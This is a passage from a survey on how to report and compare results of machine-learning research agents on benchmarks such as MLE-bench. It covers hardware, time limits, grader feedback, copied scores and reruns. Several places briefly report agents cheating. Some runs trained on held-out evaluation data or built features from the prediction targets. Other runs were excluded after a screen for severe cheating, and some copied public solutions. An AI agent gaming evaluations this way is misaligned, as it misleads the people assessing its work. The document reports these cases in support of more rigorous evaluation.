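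Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, focus on tools and cost. Their suite of 11 benchmarks tests agents on scientific work, such as searching the literature and analysing data. One of its principles is that a benchmark should supply standard tools, because otherwise a winning agent may simply have had a better source of information. The leaderboard puts each agent in one of three classes:

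- Standard: the agent used only the supplied tools.
- Custom interface: the agent used its own tools, but with equivalent access, such as the same collection of papers with the same cut-off date.
- Fully custom: the agent had tools beyond those limits.

The team's own agent, Asta v0, scored 53.0% at $3.40 per problem, about eleven times the cost of a simple agent with GPT-5, which scored 44.0% at $0.31. Because Asta v0 is labeled fully custom and the simple agent standard, the nine-point lead can't be credited to better planning alone.

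Bragg and colleagues calculate costs from records of model use and a single fixed price list, so a price cut doesn't make agents tested later look more efficient than earlier ones. If they update the list, they recalculate every entry. They report total costs because prices per token can mislead. Some weaker models cost 3 to 25 times less per token but took more steps or got stuck in loops, which made the simple agent twice as expensive to run with them.

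AstaBench's method for calculating cost counts only model fees. This is enough for AstaBench because it leaves out the GPU tasks from one of its component benchmarks, but an MLE-bench entry would also need to include GPU-hours.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed agents that operate software, robots and laboratory equipment. They propose that every evaluation report six things:

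1. The exact model and its settings.
2. The scaffold, including its memory, tools, retries and sub-agents.
3. The environment, including network access, credentials and any effect on other people.
4. Separate counts of tasks attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and verified from outside.
5. Repeated trials, cost, delays, human interventions and the severity of failures.
6. Records of the agent's actions, subject to privacy and security.

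The fourth item would be useful on MLE-bench, where a medal rate doesn't show whether an agent followed the rules or whether outsiders could check. An agent can complete the task by producing a medal-winning file and still have copied a public solution.

The next table compares the proposals on the settings that matter for research agents. "Fixed" means that AstaBench sets the item for everyone.

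| Item | Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Zhang and colleagues | Bragg and colleagues | Zhu and Cai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | Partly | No | No |
| Time limit | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Network access | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Supplied knowledge | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Feedback from the grader | No | No | No | No |
| Task list and version | Yes | No | Fixed | No |
| Grader or judge version | Yes | No | Fixed | No |
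| Repeated runs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Selection of results | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

No proposal has an explicit field for what the grader revealed during a run, although this was the main issue in the MLE-bench dispute. Only the Harness Card covers hardware, under the broad term "runtime substrate". These lists are meant for agents in general, many of which spend little time training models.

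Official guidance doesn't require teams that submit to MLE-bench to report any of these items. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to language-model benchmarks. NIST intends the guide for voluntary use, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also notes. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance in July that doesn't cover agent evaluations. The network notes that many of the practices still apply to agents, but it refers readers to other sources, including the NIST draft, for advice on scaffolds and sandboxes.

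### A minimum set for research agents

A combined list of what to report for machine learning research agents needs eleven items, in addition to the exact versions of the model and scaffold and the dates of the runs. The dates matter because a provider can change the model it serves under a given name without notice.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Hardware | GPU type and number, processor cores, guaranteed memory, and the memory use at which the system ends the run |
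| Time | The type of limit, the limit given in the prompt, any delays excluded, and the time actually used |
| Network access | Separate answers for packages, pretrained weights, other language models and web search |
| Supplied knowledge | The sources of any prepared material, and whether it includes solutions to the benchmark's tasks |
| Grader feedback | What the grader returned, whether it reached the model or only the scaffold, and the number of calls |
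| Tasks | The full list or a named subset, and the benchmark version |
| Grader or judge | The software version and, for a language-model judge, its exact version, instructions and context limit |
| Repeated runs | The number of runs, the result of each, and how crashed or missing runs count |
| Selection | How the agent chose its submission, and how the team chose which runs and settings to report |
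| Cost | Tokens, model fees with the date of the prices, and GPU-hours |
| Logs | Which records are public, and which a reviewer could inspect privately |

A report should state how many times an agent could call the evaluator, because the type of feedback means little without that number. *When AI Designs AI* (2026), a study of how agents design machine learning methods, gives both. Its evaluator returned a single score, and each agent could have up to ten solutions evaluated within 24 hours on one V100.

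An agent chooses among its candidate solutions, and then its developers choose which results to publish. If a team tries ten configurations and reports only the best one, the score can be partly luck even if every setting in the report is accurate. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of research agents on 36 tasks, gives both the average and the best of three runs, so readers can see how much picking the best run raises the score.

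Versions and logs matter because benchmarks contain mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16, the grader had rejected correct work, and in seven, the task was broken. One task required the agent to read the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another five runs couldn't be classified from the public records. Fixing such faults can raise scores by itself, as it did with Terminal-Bench 2.1.

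### One leaderboard entry, filled in

LoongFlow is a good test of the list because its developers published their code and other people examined it closely. The first column of answers comes from the leaderboard on Chan and colleagues' code page. The second comes from LoongFlow's code and public descriptions of the entry.

| Item | Leaderboard | Other public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Not listed | Two A10s or two H20s |
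| Time | 24 hours | The run can stop earlier, depending on the test score |
| Network access | Not listed | Not established |
| Supplied knowledge | Not listed | Not established |
| Grader feedback | A tick for "Known Leakage" | The code grades every new solution, and the score guides the search; number of calls not established |
| Tasks | All 75 competitions, with a score for each complexity level | Benchmark version not established |
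| Grader or judge | Not listed | Version not established |
| Repeated runs | A standard error of 0.76 points | Number of runs not established |
| Selection | Not listed | Test scores decide which solutions the search builds on; rule for the final submission not established |
| Cost | Not listed | Not established |
| Logs | Code and grading reports available | Full run logs not established |

"Not established" doesn't mean that the developers concealed something. A reader could probably fill in several more answers from the code and the grading reports. But most leaderboard readers won't check those sources, and none of the eleven items here is complete without them.

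The leaderboard's time entry of 24 hours is correct, but it can mislead readers. Some runs may have taken much less time if the search stopped as soon as its test score was high enough.

The most useful missing number is probably the count of grader calls per run, because the leaderboard would show the same tick for five calls as for 500.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Most of the information for the eleven items already exists when a run starts, because someone has to choose the machine, the time limit and the permissions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote about 30 lines of code for each of two open-source scaffolds to save a run's settings to a file automatically. Once a team has installed something similar, each further report takes almost no extra work, even for a small academic team.

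A full statement can also be short. This invented example covers all eleven items:

> Each run had one A10 GPU, 36 vCPUs and 440 GB of guaranteed memory, and ended if it exceeded that memory. The prompt gave a limit of 24 hours, including API delays, and the average run took 21 hours. The agent could install packages and download pretrained weights, but could not search the web or call other language models. It had no prepared knowledge. The grader returned only "valid" or "invalid", and the agent used it 14 times per run on average. The agent submitted the candidate with the best validation score. We ran all 75 competitions three times with the March 2026 version of the benchmark and its grader, counted crashes as failures, and list every result. We tried no other settings. Each pass through the 75 competitions used 900 million tokens and 1,575 GPU-hours, and cost $2,100 in model fees at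 May 2026 prices. All logs are public.

Some items are harder to provide, because public logs need storage and checks for private data, and repeated runs can cost thousands of dollars. But a team that can afford only one run can still report that. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build evaluations, reports that it ran each of its nine agents once, with a budget of three hours, $100 for the agent's own model use and $100 for testing.

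Companies may object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for prompts, the contents of a knowledge base and full logs. It applies much less to the number of GPUs, the time limit or whether the agent could search the web, because competitors would learn little from these settings about how to build the agent.

A report can give some information about sensitive items without disclosing them in full. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's format accepts a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from its text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but a reviewer who is later shown the prompt can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. For a knowledge base, the team could name the kinds of sources and state whether it had removed material on the benchmark's tasks. AstaBench's leaderboard accepts closed systems and labels them as closed, so a company can take part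 without publishing everything.

Teams may also worry that disclosure will make their results look weaker. Anand offers a little evidence against this. Anand compared 60 reported improvements with an estimate of measurement error. Of the 35 improvements from papers that stated both the judge and the number of test items, 14 were larger than the estimate, compared with 6 of the other 25. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Anand applied an error estimate from one benchmark to results from many others.

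False statements are a more serious problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's software checks that a report has the required fields, but it would accept false or even absurd values. They found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions. But they didn't rerun any experiments, so they could have caught only errors visible in the papers or code.

A detailed statement is easier to disprove than a vague one. If a team reports 14 calls to a grader that returned only "valid" or "invalid", one log containing a test score would contradict the claim. "No test-set signals reached the agent" leaves more room for argument. Recording the calls automatically should also prevent some honest mistakes, although a dishonest team could edit the logs. Leaderboard organizers could require logs from a few competitions chosen after the team submits its scores. This would take less work than reviewing everything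 and would make a false report riskier.

Standard fields also reduce a team's incentive to withhold settings, because readers can see the gap when the leaderboard displays "not disclosed" next to a score. This works only if maintainers use the label for every undisclosed setting and avoid ambiguous marks such as the dash in the "Known Leakage" column.

The last objection is that even complete disclosure doesn't make scores comparable. Readers who know that MARS+ had far more computing power than R&D-Agent still can't tell which would do better under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They argue that comparing models requires either one scaffold for all of them or a planned experiment that varies both model and scaffold, and that disclosure is needed in either case.

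Disclosure lets readers find the comparisons that are already sound. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards group entries with the same benchmark version and scaffold, and maintainers could also group them by hardware, time limits and grader feedback. On MLE-bench, grouping by hardware and time limit would put Operand ensemble in the same group as OpenAI's own AIDE entry, since both used the recommended setup, but it would leave many of the other entries with nothing to be compared with.

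## Borrowed scores, matched reruns and fixed environments

Rerunning an existing agent on all of MLE-bench takes thousands of GPU-hours, so to compare a new agent with an existing one, most teams copy the existing agent's published score into their own table. The copied score often appears without the hardware, time limit and number of seeds used to produce it.

### Tables built from copied scores

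Li and colleagues compare FM Agent with eight other agents and take all eight scores from MLE-bench's published results. Their table gives no hours or hardware for any agent, including FM Agent. On the leaderboard, three of the eight had 12 hours, four had 24 and one had 36.

The paper reports a score of 43.56%, 4.0 points above the previous best, Operand ensemble, at 39.56%. It gives uncertainties of 1.78 and 3.26 points for the two scores, while the leaderboard gives 0.89 and 0.44 for the same entries. The lead is about one standard error of the difference using the paper's uncertainties, which could easily be chance, but about four using the leaderboard's. It is unclear why the two sets of uncertainties differ.

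*Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) presents HASTE, an agent that saves lessons from each competition for use in later ones. The paper's table of Lite scores lists each agent's model and hours, but not its GPU or number of seeds. HASTE scores 77.3% at 12 hours, just below MARS+, which scores 78.8% at 24 hours.

HASTE's figure combines more than one pass through the benchmark. On the first pass, with no saved lessons, the agent won medals in 9 of 22 competitions (40.9%). It then loaded its general lessons, retried the 13 competitions it had failed and won 8 more medals. It did not rerun the 9 competitions where it already had a medal, so its total could not fall. The leaderboard usually averages complete runs, in which an agent can win a medal in the first run and miss it in the second.

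Some of the gain would have come from the second try alone. If each failed competition had a 20% chance of a medal on a retry, HASTE would have won 2.6 more medals on average, or about 12 percentage points, without learning anything. Medal results also determined which competitions it retried, so the grader influenced the score even though the agent saw no test labels while it worked. Kim and colleagues call the 77.3% a single-seed campaign result, but a reader who sees only the table's "12h" can't tell that 13 of the competitions had at least two runs.

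A copied score can reverse the order of two agents. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports a medal rate of 70.2% across all 75 competitions. The best earlier score in its table is 65.3%, for MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper compares agents by elapsed time because their hardware varies. ScienceFlow had up to two GPUs for 24 hours, while MLEvolve had one H200 for 12 hours.

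The same paper estimates that ScienceFlow would have scored 63.6% with at most one GPU per competition, turning its 4.9-point lead into a 1.7-point deficit. The extra GPU could therefore account for the whole lead, although the estimate comes from records of how many GPUs each task used, not from new runs, and an agent that knew it had one GPU might have planned better.

Chen, Peng and colleagues handle copied scores more carefully in the Pro² Agent paper. They say that the published results come from each system's "native settings" and rely on separate experiments to test their method. In one, they gave three versions of their agent the same models and tools and graded each version's first complete solution on Lite, before any score-guided improvement. A plain coding loop won medals in 12.1% of competitions, a version with web search in 28.8%, and the full agent in 57.6%. The same table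 lists MARS at 28.8%, but that score comes from public records of runs with a different model, so only the other three rows are matched.

Copied scores can also mislead in columns other than the medal rate. The table in the MARS paper gives KAPSO 50.7% for valid submissions, 50.7% for beating the median human and 50.7% for medals. The KAPSO team probably never submitted results for runs without a medal. Otherwise, KAPSO failed to produce a usable file half the time and won a medal with every file it did produce. The leaderboard marks KAPSO's score as having missing results, which it counts as failures. If so, the medal rate could be correct, but the other two columns would be almost useless for judging the agent.

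### Rerunning the rivals

Chen and colleagues also ran AIDE and AIRA-dojo themselves under the same conditions as MARS, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, three times each. These reruns make it possible to check how misleading the copied scores would have been. The leaderboard lists AIDE at 17.1% with o1-preview on an A10 and AIRA-dojo at 31.6% with o3 on an H200.

| MARS's lead, in points | Using the leaderboard score | Using the matched rerun |
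|---|---|---|
| Over AIDE, MARS with Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9 | 23.6 |
| Over AIRA-dojo, MARS with Gemini 3 Pro | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Over AIDE, MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Over AIRA-dojo, MARS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.5 | 18.7 |

The leaderboard scores overstate MARS's lead in three rows and understate it in the last, where AIRA-dojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.4% on the A100, well below its leaderboard score. In matched runs, MARS leads AIRA-dojo by about 18 points with either model. That consistency is good evidence that something in the MARS scaffold helps, although its web search may be part of the reason.

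The gap between the two older agents changed more. AIRA-dojo leads AIDE by 14.5 points on the leaderboard, but by only 1.3 points in the reruns with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. Both of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Much of the leaderboard gap probably came from the newer model and faster GPU, though AIRA-dojo's scaffold may also suit o3 better than it suits Gemini.

On the same machine, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised AIDE's score by 9.3 points, MARS's by 12.9 and AIRA-dojo's by 13.4. A paper that compares a new agent on a current model with old agents on old models therefore attributes gains from the newer model to its scaffold.

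The reruns required 12 passes through the benchmark (two rivals × two models × three seeds), or 12 × 1,800 = 21,600 GPU-hours, before any run of MARS itself. More compute wouldn't fix their other weakness, which is that MARS's developers ran competing agents they knew less well than their own. AIRA-dojo's developers might have chosen other settings for Gemini or for a single A100.

### The same machines with different rules

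*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) does not compare its agent, Praxist, with the leaderboard, partly because the leaderboard's entries average several seeds. Another reason not to compare them is that Praxist could have up to eight experiments in progress per competition, each scheduled on its own H100, while many leaderboard entries had one GPU in total.

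For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. Both agents used the same pool of H100s and the same grader, and each made one pass through the 75 competitions. Praxist won 60 medals (80.0%) and Claude Code won 55 (73.3%).

The comparison matched the machines and the grader, but Praxist used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The result therefore compares two complete packages and can't show which scaffold is better.

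Li, Murtadha and colleagues also treated rejected runs differently for Praxist and Claude Code. On nine tasks, they excluded the whole line of work behind Praxist's best attempt and substituted a clean submission from elsewhere in the run. Claude Code had no accepted score on five tasks after a screen for severe cheating, and these counted as no medal. It won medals in 55 of the 70 tasks with a score, or 78.6%. At that rate, the other five would have brought it to about 59 medals, one behind Praxist, though those five may have been harder than average. Praxist's lead in gold medals, 49 to 34, is too large for five tasks to explain.

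Praxist's result for each task is its highest-scoring "official attempt" that passed the integrity check. If "official" means the benchmark's grader scored the attempt, as the wording suggests, the submission was chosen partly by its test score. Brilliantov and colleagues found that choosing submissions this way added 2 to 20 points in their experiment.

### One name for different tasks

Two agents can also share a machine, a grader and a benchmark name but still face different tasks. For example, replacing the taxi-fare competition with Spaceship Titanic raised Orze's (2026) Lite score from 86.4% to 90.9%.

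This may be an honest mistake. MLE-bench's software can grade Spaceship Titanic, and Chan and colleagues use that competition as the example in their instructions for grading a single file.

At 90.9%, Orze ties with Disarray, which used test-set feedback. At 86.4%, it falls behind Disarray but stays ahead of the best Lite score in the main table, 80.3%. A corrected grader might restore the missing taxi medal, but the same grader scored the other agents, so a fair correction would regrade them too.

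Orze's submission reports one 24-hour run on an H100 and gives the uncertainty as "± 0.00", but estimating a standard error requires at least two runs. Three-seed entries on the leaderboard typically have standard errors of 1.5 to 3 points on Lite. Multiplying these by the square root of three gives a single run's typical distance from the agent's average, which is 2.6 to 5.2 points. Orze's corrected lead of about six points could therefore be partly luck.

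Other versions of MLE-bench are easier to recognise because their names or measures differ. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 competitions and reported percentile rank as well as medals. Upgini, a leaderboard for tabular data, rescores existing runs on only the tabular competitions, using a normalised score instead of the medal rate. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 30-task and 51-task versions alongside Lite and the full benchmark.

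Percentile rank and medal rate can put two agents in opposite orders. Suppose two competitions each have 2,000 human teams, so that bronze requires 200th place or better. Agent A places 150th in one and 1,900th in the other, while Agent B places 250th in both. Agent A has the higher medal rate, but Agent B has the higher average percentile rank.

| | Medal rate | Average percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
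| Agent A | 50% | 48.8 |
| Agent B | 0% | 87.5 |

Agent A wins on medals, and Agent B wins easily on percentile rank. If a paper reports only one of these measures, readers can't calculate the other unless the paper also publishes the result for each competition.

### What each remedy would cost

Four changes could make future scores easier to compare. The costs below are for one agent on all of MLE-bench, with one GPU and three seeds unless stated otherwise.

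| Remedy | What it controls | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | Hardware, time, network access and grader feedback | 5,400 GPU-hours | What the agent could do with more |
| Separate divisions for fixed and free hardware | The same settings, but only in the fixed division | 5,400 GPU-hours for the fixed division, plus any free entry | How to compare entries in the free division |
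| Scores at several budgets | Everything except the budget | 9,450 GPU-hours for separate runs at 6, 12 and 24 hours | Which budget matters to the reader |
| Third-party reruns | The settings, and who runs and grades the agent | 5,400 GPU-hours, at the evaluator's expense | Agents whose software isn't available |

PaperBench needs fewer GPU-hours but more money for models. Running o1 once on its 20 papers cost about $8,000 at 2025 prices, so comparing four such agents with three runs each would cost about $96,000. Grading would add nearly $16,000 with the original judge. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen a lot since then, but newer agents tend to use more tokens.

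### Fixed environments

A small benchmark can keep nearly all settings fixed at low cost. For TML-bench, Pinchuk ran ten models with the same scaffold on four tabular competitions. The agents had no internet access. The competitions began after the models' training data ended, which reduces the risk that a model had memorized a solution. Each result is the median of five successful runs. One model's runs take at most about 11 hours in total, and the full suite costs about $10.

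The low cost depends on small datasets and time limits of 4 to 20 minutes. TML-bench therefore can't show how an agent would use a day on a large image competition, where hardware matters most.

TML-bench's scores are also relative. Within each competition and time limit, the best model gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between according to their results. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.928, 0.926 and 0.813. The middle one scores (0.926 − 0.813)/(0.928 − 0.813) ≈ 0.98. If the weakest model is removed, the same 0.926 becomes the worst result and scores 0. Readers therefore can't compare normalised scores from two papers that run TML-bench on different sets of models, even if the environments are identical.

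Results also vary when the environment is fixed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times, with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. They scored the predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

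The typical run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst combinations' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one ranked higher 28 to 44% of the time. They calculated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

A standard approximation shows where such numbers come from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

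n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

runs, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. With σ = 0.0107 and a gap of 0.005, n is about 72.

MLE-bench needs far fewer passes because averaging over 75 competitions removes much of the noise. MARS+ has a standard error of 0.8 points from three seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between seeds. Detecting a two-point gap between two agents with that much variation would take about eight seeds each, or 14,400 GPU-hours per agent. The recommended three seeds would usually be enough to detect a ten-point gap. Fixing the environment therefore helps right away with comparing agents that are far apart, but confirming a small gap still takes a lot of compute.

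A ranking of models may also depend on the scaffold. In the flight experiment, a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091 across three agents, but by 0.0152 with one of them, called pi. TML-bench avoids this variation by using one scaffold for all models, but its ranking may apply only to that scaffold.

A fixed machine also does not stop agents from breaking the rules. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, trained on data reserved for evaluation or calculated features from the data they were supposed to predict. Removing those ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, so someone still has to check the code before a benchmark reports its top result.

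### Fixed and free divisions

Requiring every agent to run on the same machine is unfair to agents designed for more computing power. AIRA2, whose workers share their discoveries, did much better on eight GPUs than on one. A single-GPU benchmark would miss most of the benefit of that design, and its ranking would be of little use to a company with eight GPUs.

Such agents can compete in a separate division. MLPerf, an industry benchmark of how fast machines train and run models, has long had two divisions. The closed division requires everyone to use an equivalent of the same reference model, so that the results can be used to compare machines, while the open division lets entrants change the model. MLE-bench would instead need a closed division that fixes the machine, so that the results can be used to compare agents.

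A fixed division would be easy for maintainers to set up, but teams would have to enter it. MLE-bench already recommends a machine and a time limit, and only one outside entry had used both by March 2026. A team with a high score on two H100s has little reason to pay for another 5,400 GPU-hours on an old A10 and publish a lower score. Maintainers could require a fixed-division result before accepting a free-division result, though small groups would then have to pay for two sets of runs. Maintainers would also need to update the standard machine periodically, and each update would start a new series of scores.

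The free division would still have the current leaderboard's problems. Labeling its entries with hardware and time would help readers, but it wouldn't make an agent with eight GPUs comparable to one with a single GPU.

### Scores at several budgets

Budget curves are a better answer to the objection about larger agents, because one graph can show both how an agent performs on a small machine and how much it gains from a large one. The AIRA2 results already allow this comparison at 1, 4 and 8 GPUs.

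They can also show differences in efficiency that a single score doesn't. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 4-hour version of MARS won medals in 28.4% of competitions at a reported cost of $9.60, while AIRA-dojo needed 24 hours and $39.00 to reach 24.4%.

When score curves cross, the ranking depends on the time budget. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, compares agents with human experts at several time budgets. In the original experiments, the agents were well ahead with two hours per task, and the experts were well ahead with 32. Reporting only one of those budgets would have been misleading. The ranking of models in OWE-Bench's time sweep also changed with the time budget.

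In a curve of performance against time budget, only the budget should change between points. In TML-bench, the 20-minute limit also comes with its own instructions, which tell the agent to focus on XGBoost, so a gain over the 10-minute result may come from the instructions instead of the extra time. Pinchuk found only 23 of 40 curves in which performance never got worse as the limit rose. Many of the drops in the other curves are probably noise, since each point is based on five runs.

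Teams can draw a curve with less compute by grading one long run at several points, but some agents pace themselves by the deadline, as Opus did in OWE-Bench. Using a separate run for each time limit avoids this problem. For limits of 6, 12 and 24 hours, these runs take (6 + 12 + 24) × 75 = 3,150 GPU-hours per seed, compared with 1,800 for the 24-hour run alone. Varying the number of GPUs takes more, since full 24-hour runs on one, two and four GPUs would use (1 + 2 + 4) × 1,800 = 12,600 GPU-hours per seed.

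The curve should also show what the agent would have submitted at each moment. *ScienceFlow* plots the share of Lite competitions in which the agent has reached a medal at least once, which rises from 77.3% after 12 hours to 80.3% after 24. That share can never fall, whereas AIDE's hourly medal count sometimes did, because it was based on the agent's own choice of solution. Plotting the two on one graph would therefore favour ScienceFlow.

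### Reruns by a third party

An outside evaluator doesn't have the conflict of interest that a competitor has when rerunning a rival's method. As outside evaluators, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using shared evaluation software. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Consistent settings let them study questions that can't be answered by comparing scores from separate sources. For example, they found that asking models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

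The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks don't include MLE-bench or PaperBench, which cost much more per task. The leaderboard's average run cost about $2, while running o1 on each PaperBench paper cost about $400 in model fees. The $40,000 spent on the leaderboard's runs would have paid for five passes of o1 through PaperBench, with nothing left for grading.

Access is a bigger obstacle on MLE-bench. Only nine of the outside entries in the main table had complete public code in March 2026. Rerunning those nine with one GPU and three seeds would take 9 × 5,400 = 48,600 GPU-hours and leave the rest of the table unchanged. Companies could give an evaluator private access to their agents, as some already do for safety testing. Even then, some older entries may be impossible to repeat exactly because providers withdraw models.

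An evaluator can rerun agents on a subset of the competitions, like the 30 that Brilliantov and colleagues used. At 24 hours per competition on one GPU, each agent would need 720 GPU-hours per seed, so three agents with three seeds each would need 6,480. To keep developers from blaming a poor result on bad settings, the evaluator could let each team choose its agent's configuration in advance, using practice competitions that don't count toward the score.
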